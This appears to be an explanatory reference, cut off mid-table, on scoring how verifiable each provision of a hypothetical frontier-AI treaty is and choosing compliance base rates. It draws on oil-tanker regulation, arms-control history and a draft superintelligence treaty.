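# Scoring how checkable each provision of an AI treaty is, and choosing its compliance base rate

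## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Forecasting compliance with an international agreement means estimating the probability that its parties will do what they promised over a stated period. Suppose several states agree to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a forecaster must estimate how likely they are to keep the agreement for five years. No binding treaty limiting frontier AI has a compliance record, so the forecaster has to use one from arms control or another field in which states have promised restraint.

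A forecast of whether a rule will be kept should count only material violations, which are breaches large enough to defeat the rule's purpose. Any agreement that runs for years will have late reports and technical faults, and a forecaster who counts those as breaches will predict failure every time. A hidden data centre holding as many chips as the whole agreement allows would be a material violation, but an inventory that arrives a month late would not.

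### Base rates and reference classes

Such a forecast usually starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The full set of comparable cases is the reference class. Suppose a forecaster collects 20 past agreements and finds that the parties to 14 of them went five years without a material violation. The base rate of compliance is 14/20, or 70%. Someone who knew nothing else about the new agreement would start at 70% and adjust as they learned more.

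The base rate depends on which cases go into the class, and there is no formula for how narrow the class should be. Suppose that 8 of the 20 agreements let inspectors in, and that the parties kept 7 of those 8, against 7 of the 12 agreements without inspectors. A new agreement with inspectors would then start at 88% and one without them at 58%. The narrower class is more like the case at hand, but it has fewer cases, so each one affects the rate more. One more violation among the 8 would lower their rate to 75%, while one more among the 20 would lower the general rate only from 70% to 65%.

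### Why one rate for a whole treaty misleads

A provision is one obligation in a treaty that a party can keep or break separately from the others. A single AI treaty might contain both a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, and a ban on a type of research, which leaves little behind to count.

Suppose parties keep the first sort of provision, on chips, 90% of the time and the second, on research, 40% of the time (these figures are again invented). The average, 65%, is 25 percentage points too low for the chip provision and 25 points too high for the research provision. It also overstates the chance that the parties keep the whole treaty. If compliance with each provision is independent of compliance with the other, that chance is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If the two are linked, it can be as low as 30% (0.9 + 0.4 − 1) or as high as 40%, since the parties cannot keep both provisions more often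 than they keep the one they keep less often.

An average is also easy to inflate. Adding nine provisions with a 90% chance of compliance to a research ban with a 40% chance raises the average to 85%, but doesn't make compliance with the ban any more likely. If the nine provisions require filing paperwork and the ban is the reason for the treaty, the 85% figure is close to useless.

Provisions often fail together, because a government that walks out of a treaty abandons the easy obligations along with the hard ones. This limits how far a forecaster can treat provisions as independent, but separate figures for each provision are still useful. Suppose the chip limit fails only if the whole treaty collapses, which has a 10% chance, and the research ban has a 40% chance of holding. The ban can hold only if the treaty survives, so its chance of holding in a surviving treaty is 40/90, or about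 44%. A forecaster cannot recover that number from an average across the provisions.

The more serious drawback of dividing treaties up is that each group contains fewer past cases. Whether dividing them is still worthwhile depends on how much the groups differ, and for AI there is some reason to think they differ a good deal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, studied five families of possible international AI agreements. It concluded that those resembling older agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources are roughly as verifiable as their historical counterparts, while others pose new problems. If that is right, the historical record applies to some parts of an AI treaty much better than to others, and a forecaster needs to know which parts those are.

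### Four kinds of AI provision

Advanced AI runs on specialised processors (chips), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Developers train a model by using chips to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly until it performs well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Algorithms are the methods for designing, training and running a model, and better ones let developers achieve more with the same chips.

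A chip-count limit caps the number of AI chips a party may hold, or requires the party to register them, regardless of how the chips are used. Its appeal is that large numbers of chips are hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, describes a large training cluster as a physical industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. The same cluster may also serve commercial products, permitted research and military work, so counting the chips does not show what they are used for.

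A training-run cap limits the computation used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Daley examines a similar rule, a hypothetical one between the US and China, under which each side could carry out a training run above a set amount of computation only if it declared the run in advance and accepted monitoring. He thinks training is a defensible thing to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

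He also points out two ways around the cap. The first is algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a run at the cap yields what used to take twice as much computation, without breaking any rule. The second is to use more computation at inference. Developers can get new abilities out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, with no new training run to declare.

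A research ban is meant to address the first of those gaps by prohibiting work that would make AI algorithms more capable. Much of that work consists of ideas, code and small experiments, so this ban is the hardest of the four to imagine an inspector enforcing.

A deployment rule is a condition on how anyone may use or release a trained model. It might require tests before release or forbid certain military uses. Compliance is hard to check because the evidence is inside the computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Certain recent chips support confidential computing, which allows credible claims about data without revealing the data, but for now only at limited scale and for material of low sensitivity. The group expects that a scalable system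 for the most sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort to build.

### Verification, verifiability and verification intensity

Verification is any process by which one party assesses whether another is keeping an agreement. States do some of it without the other side's cooperation, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which are called national technical means. On-site inspection requires cooperation, because the inspected state must let people from the other side or from a joint body into its facilities.

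Verifiability is a separate idea, meaning how well compliance with a provision could be checked, given its subject and the available tools. Daley uses an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in place and is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. A limit on silos is therefore more verifiable than a ban on biological weapons, even before either is drafted.

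Verification intensity is how much checking an agreement's text provides for, which may be less than what is possible. A chip-count limit that requires only a yearly declaration has high verifiability but low intensity. Conversely, a research ban might allow inspectors unlimited visits to every laboratory in the country and still leave them unable to tell whether a researcher had improved an algorithm.

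Intensity tends to fall short of what is possible because checking can reveal sensitive information beyond whether a state is complying. Daley notes that a monitor might want chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload to confirm that a training run stayed under its threshold. The monitor could also learn from these how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. States therefore negotiate over how much checking to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven, because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In Daley's account, each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty the two countries signed later that year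 left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

The parties' compliance record under the 1963 treaty is evidence about the tests it covered, but poor evidence about how they would have complied with a ban on underground tests, which negotiators dropped partly because they could not agree on how to check it. For the same reason, a reference class of past treaties probably contains too few hard-to-check provisions.

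The record's second flaw is that it contains only the violations somebody found, so it can overstate compliance, especially with provisions that are weakly checked or can't be checked at all. The detection probability is the chance that someone discovers a violation, if one occurs, within a stated time. If parties secretly broke 4 out of 10 provisions of some kind and the detection probability was 25%, on average one of the four violations would be discovered, and the record would show 90% compliance when the true rate was 60%.

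### AI agreements in early December 2026

As of early December 2026, no agreement sets a binding limit on frontier AI. The most prominent American agreement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outsiders can find out whether a company has appointed an auditor if the company announces it, but their ability to judge whether the controls work depends on what the auditor sees and is willing to publish. The accord also creates no obligations between states, so even perfect adherence would add little to a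 record of treaty compliance.

The main diplomatic development is a set of talks between the United States and China. In September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's commerce ministry counts a session held in September, during trade consultations in the United States, as the first round (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) gave 27 November as the date of the second (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). By early December, no report had emerged that the second round took place or that either side had cancelled it, so a forecaster should treat it as scheduled but unconfirmed.

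A meeting between two delegations is easy to confirm once either government publishes an account. The incident channel is harder to check. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said before the November talks that they would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. Without a published threshold for what each side must report, an absence of alerts could mean either that no incident occurred or that one side chose not to report it.

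Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also reached an understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is a deployment rule, and about as hard to check as one can be. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, is only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether one approval would be enough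 for a whole operation or a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has published an answer or a way to check compliance.

American restrictions on chip sales to China, which the Commerce Department tightened on 16 November, are unilateral. They cover hardware that officials can count, but they don't depend on any promise by China.

### The steps of the method

With no AI record to count, the method borrows the record of older provisions that resemble each part of the new agreement. The scoring scale and the four classes below are this reference's own construction, assembled from published scales, and no treaty body uses them. The steps run in this order:

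1. Divide the agreement into provisions. A draft AI treaty serves as the example text.
2. Score each provision from 0 to 3 on six items: footprint, distinguishability, precision, access, timeliness and readiness.
3. Use the scores and the text to place the provision in one of four classes, which in descending order of checking are inspected, remotely observed, self-reported and unchecked.
4. Count how often parties kept past provisions of the same class. That share is the base rate.
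5. Adjust the base rate for what is particular to the AI provision, including the violations that nobody would be likely to detect, and state the result as a probability over a fixed period.
6. Test the scores, for instance by seeing whether two people scoring the same text separately arrive at the same numbers, before relying on the forecast.

Sorting provisions by how much checking they receive helps a forecaster only if checking correlates with compliance. It plausibly does, but the selection and detection problems described above make this hard to show empirically.

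## Whether checkable provisions are kept more often

Ronald Mitchell's *Regime design matters* (1994) compared two kinds of provision in the international rules against oil tankers dumping oil at sea, and found much higher compliance with the kind that was easier to check. This is close to an ideal test, which would compare how often the same governments kept two promises they made in the same years, one easy to check and one hard.

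### Two rules for the same tankers

After delivering its oil, a tanker would take on seawater as ballast in some of its cargo tanks and wash out the others with seawater. The water mixed with oil left in the tanks, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before the next port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4% of a cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, and the total at a million tons a year or more.

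The main treaty on the subject, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), contains both kinds of provision. It limits how much oil a captain may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage in ballast, the ship may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, that means less than 7 tons instead of 400.

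The equipment rules concern the ship itself. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater ballast, so the water never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 must have one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 must have segregated tanks, and later ones must have both.

Mitchell's account of who could detect a breach, and what they could do about it, comes to this:

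| Provision | How a breach comes to light | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near coasts | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detects it |
| 60 litres per mile elsewhere | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state where the ship is registered |
| 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting states find tanks that are too clean | Courts of either state |
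| Required equipment | Inspectors in any port, or during construction | Courts of the detecting state, which may also detain the ship |

Based on cost alone, we would expect owners to comply with the discharge limits and evade the equipment rules. Segregated ballast tanks cost about $5 million per tanker, added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage and gave the owner no benefit, while careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. That saving was probably a weaker incentive than it sounds, because independent tanker owners often carried oil companies' cargo. Oil companies generally supported the discharge limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and accepted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

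Compliance was better with the equipment rules, even though they cost more. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) re-examined Mitchell's evidence in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They report that between 1954 and 1978, before the international rules began to require equipment, discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. For the equipment rules, they quote Mitchell's verdict that compliance was "almost perfect". The first result measures oil and the second measures ships, so we can't subtract one from the other to get the size of the difference. But a gap this wide in favor of the more expensive rules is hard to attribute to chance.

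### Four differences at once

The two kinds of provision differed in more than verifiability. Mitchell credits the success of the equipment rules to four features working together: they made breaches more visible, carried penalties that owners took seriously, cost governments little because they relied on existing inspections and institutions, and prevented violations.

The difference in penalties alone might explain much of the result. According to Downs and colleagues, a day's detention in port cost a tanker operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine. But a captain who broke the 60-litre limit faced prosecution in the country where the ship was registered, which might have a large shipping industry and little wish to prosecute.

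Giving people fewer opportunities to break a rule also helps prevent violations, even if inspectors are equally good at spotting each one. A captain could break a discharge limit on every voyage, at night, hundreds of miles from anyone. An owner decides whether to install ballast tanks only once, in a shipyard, and if the tanks are left out, they are still missing at every port the ship later visits.

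The 1/15,000 limit was reasonably verifiable, since a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue on the way. But the people placed to notice were in oil-exporting states, which had no obvious reason to care about oil dumped earlier in the voyage, often off another country's coast. If tankers ignored this limit as they did the others, the problem was that the people who could check had no motive to do so.

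The tanker evidence also concerns companies that governments were trying to restrain. Some of an AI treaty would restrain companies too. Daley notes that states would make the commitment, while laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would carry out much of it. The comparison fails when the government itself wants the forbidden training run, because port officials can't detain a state the way they can detain a tanker.

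### Whether detection is enough

Researchers disagree about how much checking achieves when no penalty follows. Downs and colleagues quote the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes at length and place them in what they call the managerial school. Its members hold that states generally comply, that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that punishment has little to do with whether states comply. In their view, a high chance of discovery deters deliberate violators even if no sanctions follow, because discovery reduces what a violator can expect to gain.

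Downs and colleagues reply that compliance depends on the reaction to discovery. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a party and carries a penalty of 20 if detected. The party does better to comply once the detection probability passes 50%. If the penalty is only 5, even certain detection won't deter it. The Chayeses' point still holds where discovery itself destroys the gain. This is true of a secret weapons plant, which is worth much less once a rival knows about it and can respond, but not of an import quota, which is worth just as much to the farmers it protects once it is public.

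Many violations of trade agreements are public, so trade can help test whether checkable provisions are kept more often. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty after the Second World War, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and the European Community subsidised its oilseed processors in ways that broke the rules. Some of these disputes were about ambiguous wording, but Downs and colleagues trace most of the trouble to domestic interest groups and the political rewards of protecting them, so better monitoring would have helped little.

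Both detection and response failed under the interwar naval treaties. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. Better inspection would have fixed only the detection failure.

### Compliance and effect

The largest body of evidence on treaty design seems at first to count against checking. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered the quantitative research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Their team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations, as the study's leader recounted for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically,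 according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

Only trade and finance treaties were associated with their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security were not. The researchers also compared four design features. According to *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by their own institute, Global Strategy Lab, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had the potential to improve results. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms showed no association with effectiveness.

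This finding is about effect rather than compliance. A party complies if it does what the text requires, while a treaty has an effect if the world differs from what it would have been without the treaty. If a country promises to cut a pollutant by 10% and was going to cut it by 15% anyway, it complies but the treaty has no effect. If it had planned no cut, promises 50% and manages 30%, it is in breach even though the treaty worked fairly well. The trade agreement described above fits the second pattern, since governments broke its rules openly and repeatedly while tariffs came down.

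Reviews of this kind measure outcomes that are only indirectly related to the obligation. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published protocol for one such review, lists economic growth, health status and trade flows among its indicators. These indicators don't show whether a government met a specific obligation, such as letting inspectors into a building.

There are other reasons not to read the transparency result as proof that checking is useless. Transparency can mean an annual report that a government writes about itself, which is very different from an inspector with a list of serial numbers. Negotiators may also demand more transparency where they expect more cheating, which would hide any benefit. Finding no association in 82 studies, spread over six fields and several design features, is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers call for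 better and broader evidence.

Still, if reporting and oversight reliably made treaties work, some effect would probably have shown up. Together with the tanker case, which combined checking with strong penalties, the result gives forecasters a reason to doubt that transparency provisions do much by themselves.

### Governments choose what they sign

Downs and colleagues use school orchestras to illustrate a deeper problem. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in another that hasn't. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

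Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect parties to break continually. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that they picked easy obligations. The rate doesn't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Their tariff model shows why the depth of a commitment matters. Two countries each start with a 100% tariff, and a country that cheats on an agreed reduction loses the other's cooperation for some number of periods. With the values they assume, a punishment of only two periods is enough to make cheating on a 5% reduction unprofitable. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut larger than about 37%. A record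 of 5% cuts would therefore show excellent compliance but be a poor guide to whether countries would keep a promise to cut tariffs by 30%.

Much of the Cold War record consists of provisions that were both verifiable and shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, required real reductions in launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Satellites could verify compliance by counting missile silos, but the good compliance with SALT I may have resulted from how little the agreement required.

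The later agreements are more encouraging. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole category of missiles, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut strategic warheads by 40%. Neither relied on formal enforcement, but the INF treaty included intrusive inspections. This is about the best evidence from arms control that checking can work without punishment. But Downs and colleagues warn that nobody knows how deep these cuts were compared with what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties, because its political system was disappearing.

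This criticism applies less to the tanker rules. Shipping states were not already planning to install segregated ballast tanks, and owners complied even though they lost $5 million per ship. Because the rules required a large change in behavior, the tanker study counts for more here than a high compliance rate drawn from dozens of undemanding treaties.

### Checking that exposes too much

If checking makes an agreement safer, it may seem odd that governments don't simply agree to more of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might secretly arm while another watches. In each period the first state can pay a cost, k, for an attempt that succeeds with probability λ. Success is visible at once, and the other state notices a failed attempt with probability τ. A state that is caught loses the reward for staying in the deal, which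 can be worth at most S. If G is the gain from being newly armed, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the next period, the deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S = 4, G = 8, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, which are invented values. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as the watching state would notice at least 8% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, it must notice about 22%. The detection rate needed to make a provision verifiable enough therefore rises with how quickly cheating is likely to succeed and how much the cheater would gain, so no single threshold fits every provision.

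When satellites and spies can't provide that much detection, the state being watched can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. In practice, inspectors also learn where the state is weak, and beyond some amount of inspection the watching state would rather exploit that knowledge than honour the deal. If the required detection takes more inspection than that, the two sides sign nothing.

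Between the Gulf War and 2003, inspections of Iraq would have satisfied Washington only if they covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. Iraq obstructed those visits, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A party that refuses inspectors is therefore not necessarily cheating, and a forecaster should be slow to count the refusal as a violation.

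Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because it didn't want France to find out how low its stocks of war material had run. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and states don't want to give up the civilian ones.

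Coe and Vaynman count the naval limits as a relative success, while Downs and colleagues say that the Washington Naval Treaty had the most compliance problems of any arms control agreement. Both views are defensible if applied to separate provisions. A rival could hardly miss an extra battleship, but it could miss extra weight on a ship. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The British Admiralty had accepted that spies would miss small excesses because it thought large ones would be noticed.

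The 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions after the two sides failed to agree on inspections, fits the same pattern. The disagreement was partly technical, because a cheater could weaken the seismic signal by setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity. Daley writes that the method was real but that its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a complete ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed how hard such cheating would be to carry out.

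Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Daley points out that the same analysis that could expose a forbidden AI training run could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. A government deciding whether to hand over data also has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from it.

### The weight a forecaster can put on it

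The selection effects make checking look less effective than it is. Suppose parties keep low-temptation provisions 95% of the time, whether or not anyone checks, and high-temptation provisions 85% of the time with checking and 40% without. Governments know this, so they sign high-temptation provisions only with checking. The unchecked provisions are then all low-temptation, so parties keep them more often than the checked ones.

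A forecaster looking at the signed treaties would then find that parties kept 95% of the unchecked provisions, all of which were easy. If half the checked provisions were easy and half were hard, parties would have kept 90% of those. Checking would appear to reduce compliance slightly, even though it more than doubles compliance where there is a real temptation to cheat. Undetected violations also make checking look less effective than it is. Checking could therefore have a large benefit even if the historical record shows little or no difference in compliance between checked and unchecked provisions.

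For AI, this matters most when negotiators take the unusual step of signing an unchecked provision that parties badly want to break. A research ban might well be such a provision. In the example, a forecaster who gave it the 95% rate of past unchecked provisions would overestimate compliance by 55 percentage points. The past rate is better treated as a ceiling in such a case, and the forecaster should go well below it if the banned work would quickly give a party a large advantage.

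The evidence supports a higher compliance estimate for a provision that the parties can check, such as a chip-count limit, than for a comparable provision that they can't, if three conditions hold. The treaty text must provide for the checking. Whoever does the checking must have a reason to look, which oil-exporting ports apparently lacked. And a violator who is caught must face either a penalty or a timely response from rivals. If an AI treaty let inspectors count every chip but left no one able or willing to respond to a surplus, its estimate should get little of the increase that the tanker equipment rules would otherwise support.

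None of this research shows how many percentage points to add for each improvement in checking. Mitchell's comparison covers one case and does not separate its four causes, and Hoffman and colleagues measured something else. Estimating the adjustment requires counting how often comparable provisions were kept, and Lippert's data on European arms control are one source. Until such a count shows a gap, verifiability justifies sorting provisions into separate groups but only weakly supports assigning them very different probabilities.

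## Dividing an agreement into provisions and scoring each one

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement of 15 articles, which is long enough to practise scoring on. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from training larger models and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call their thresholds guesses and expect real negotiators to spread the draft's contents over several agreements, which is another reason to score each obligation separately.

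### Listing the obligations

Treaty articles are a poor guide to dividing an agreement into provisions, because one article can contain several. Article IV of the draft, on training, contains a ban, a duty to report, a duty to admit inspectors and a rule about approved techniques. A state could keep some of these and break others, so the forecaster should record for each obligation who must comply, what the obligation covers, what threshold applies and what would count as a material violation.

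The table does this for the main obligations. The draft measures computing capacity in multiples of the speed of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. This reference adds the last column because Scher and colleagues don't define a material violation.

| Obligation | Who must comply | What it covers | Threshold | Material violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run cap (Article IV) | The state and everyone in its jurisdiction | Training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | An unauthorised run above the limit that the state conducts or knowingly tolerates |
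| Prior approval (IV) | The same | Medium-sized runs | Above 10²² FLOP | Hiding such a run from inspectors |
| Chip consolidation (V) | The state | Clusters of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Undeclared clusters totalling 100 or more |
| Production tracking (VI) | The state and its chipmakers | New AI chips | Every chip | Diverting enough chips to build such a cluster |
| Chip-use checks (VII) | Operators of declared clusters | Work done on the chips | Every declared cluster | Running chips after shutting out inspectors or disabling monitors |
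| Research ban (VIII) | The state and everyone in its jurisdiction | Research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | No number | A prohibited programme that the state runs, funds or knowingly shelters |
| Access to suspected sites (X) | The state | Challenge inspections | Entry within 24 hours | Refusing entry, or delaying it long enough to clear the site |

There is no row for deployment rules because the draft has very little on deployment. It focuses on stopping dangerous models from being trained, and it notes that controls on the use of finished models would need more invasive measures.

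The row on chip consolidation shows how a forecaster can set a material threshold when the treaty doesn't. Seventeen undeclared chips would violate Article V. But according to the paper, 16 H100s would need two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the training ban begins, while 100 would need 117 days and 1,000 would need 12 days. A forecaster could set the threshold at 100 chips, since a hidden cluster of that size could defeat the article's purpose in under four months. Another might reasonably choose 1,000, but both should set their threshold before looking at evidence about any particular country.

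The forecast also depends on which actor it covers. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a banned run must report and halt it. Suppose a company starts one in secret and its government shuts it down within a week. The company has broken the rule, but the government has done roughly what it promised, so the table counts the state as compliant. The forecast probability that at least one banned run will take place should therefore be higher than the probability that a government will cheat.

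Exceeding the threshold isn't always a breach, either. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology. In an emergency, its director could also change the thresholds for thirty days before needing the Executive Council's approval. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP that inspectors would have approved in March might be illegal in April, so the forecaster has to apply the threshold in force on the day of the run.

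In the draft, the Executive Council decides whether a violation has occurred. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block a finding against itself. A forecaster who counted only official findings would record both as compliant whatever they did. It is better to state in advance what other evidence would settle whether a violation occurred, such as inspection data from the technical body or documents that several governments have examined independently.

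### Withdrawal is a separate outcome

A state that leaves a treaty by the procedure in its text has not violated it, even though the limit no longer binds that state. The draft lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms control treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice, and its obligations continue during that time, so a banned training run in the third month of notice is a violation.

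The draft requires a state to hand over or permanently disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that wanted to leave to build better AI would have little reason to give up the hardware it needed, so it might well skip this step. Many departures would then violate the treaty, whereas leaving under an ordinary withdrawal clause would be lawful.

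How easily parties can leave an agreement may also affect how often they cheat. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that a state with too little freedom to exit is more likely to violate the agreement. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because a new competitor might build a large data centre in about that time. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

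If a treaty has no exit clause, the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply, which Finke quotes. A party may leave if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party may also leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside an AI agreement came close to overtaking those inside it.

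The historical record has to separate expiry, violation and withdrawal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, so that case includes both an alleged violation and a withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. Whoever compiles the record has to choose a rule for disputed withdrawals and apply it to every case.

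How a forecaster counts lawful exits can change a base rate a great deal. Suppose that over five years parties keep six of ten provisions, lawfully leave three and violate one. The base rate is 60% for a provision staying in force and unbroken, and 10% for a violation. Counting the lawful exits as violations would raise the second figure to 40%.

### A clause that has to be split

Article V requires each state to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility it has declared. To check compliance, inspectors would have to count the chips in the declared facilities and also establish that no such clusters exist elsewhere, which is a very different task.

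Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI hardware along similar lines into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips already under monitoring, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to stay manageable as violations require less computation, because inspectors deal with each known chip individually. Hidden chips get harder to find, since a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out.

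The timetable that Scher and colleagues propose gives some idea of how much cluster size matters. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year. These are untested planning assumptions.

The same article lets owners keep groups of up to 16 chips outside the declared facilities if they don't combine them. Governments only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation. Seven such groups contain up to 112 chips, which is enough for a material violation if someone connects them, but each group is legal until then.

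The forecaster should therefore score at least three provisions:

- The declared facilities hold the chips listed in the register.
- The state has no undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.
- The state has no smaller undeclared clusters, including any assembled from loose chips.

The register needs no further division. In one visit, an inspector could check the location, type, quantity and serial numbers it must give for the chips, even though these might legally count as four duties. Each division leaves fewer past cases to compare with, so a clause is worth splitting only when its parts are likely to end up in different classes.

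### What the published scales measure

Several researchers have already tried to grade verification. None of their scales measures compliance, but each grades something that a forecaster needs.

Two of them came out of a research sprint in April 2026, for which about 60 people spent two days with the arms control database that the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* working group built at Uppsala University. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, used it to give 31 agreements a Composite Verification Intensity Score from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables:

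| Variable | Stated weight |
|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of inspectors' access | 2.0 |
| Whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or reject them | 1.5 |
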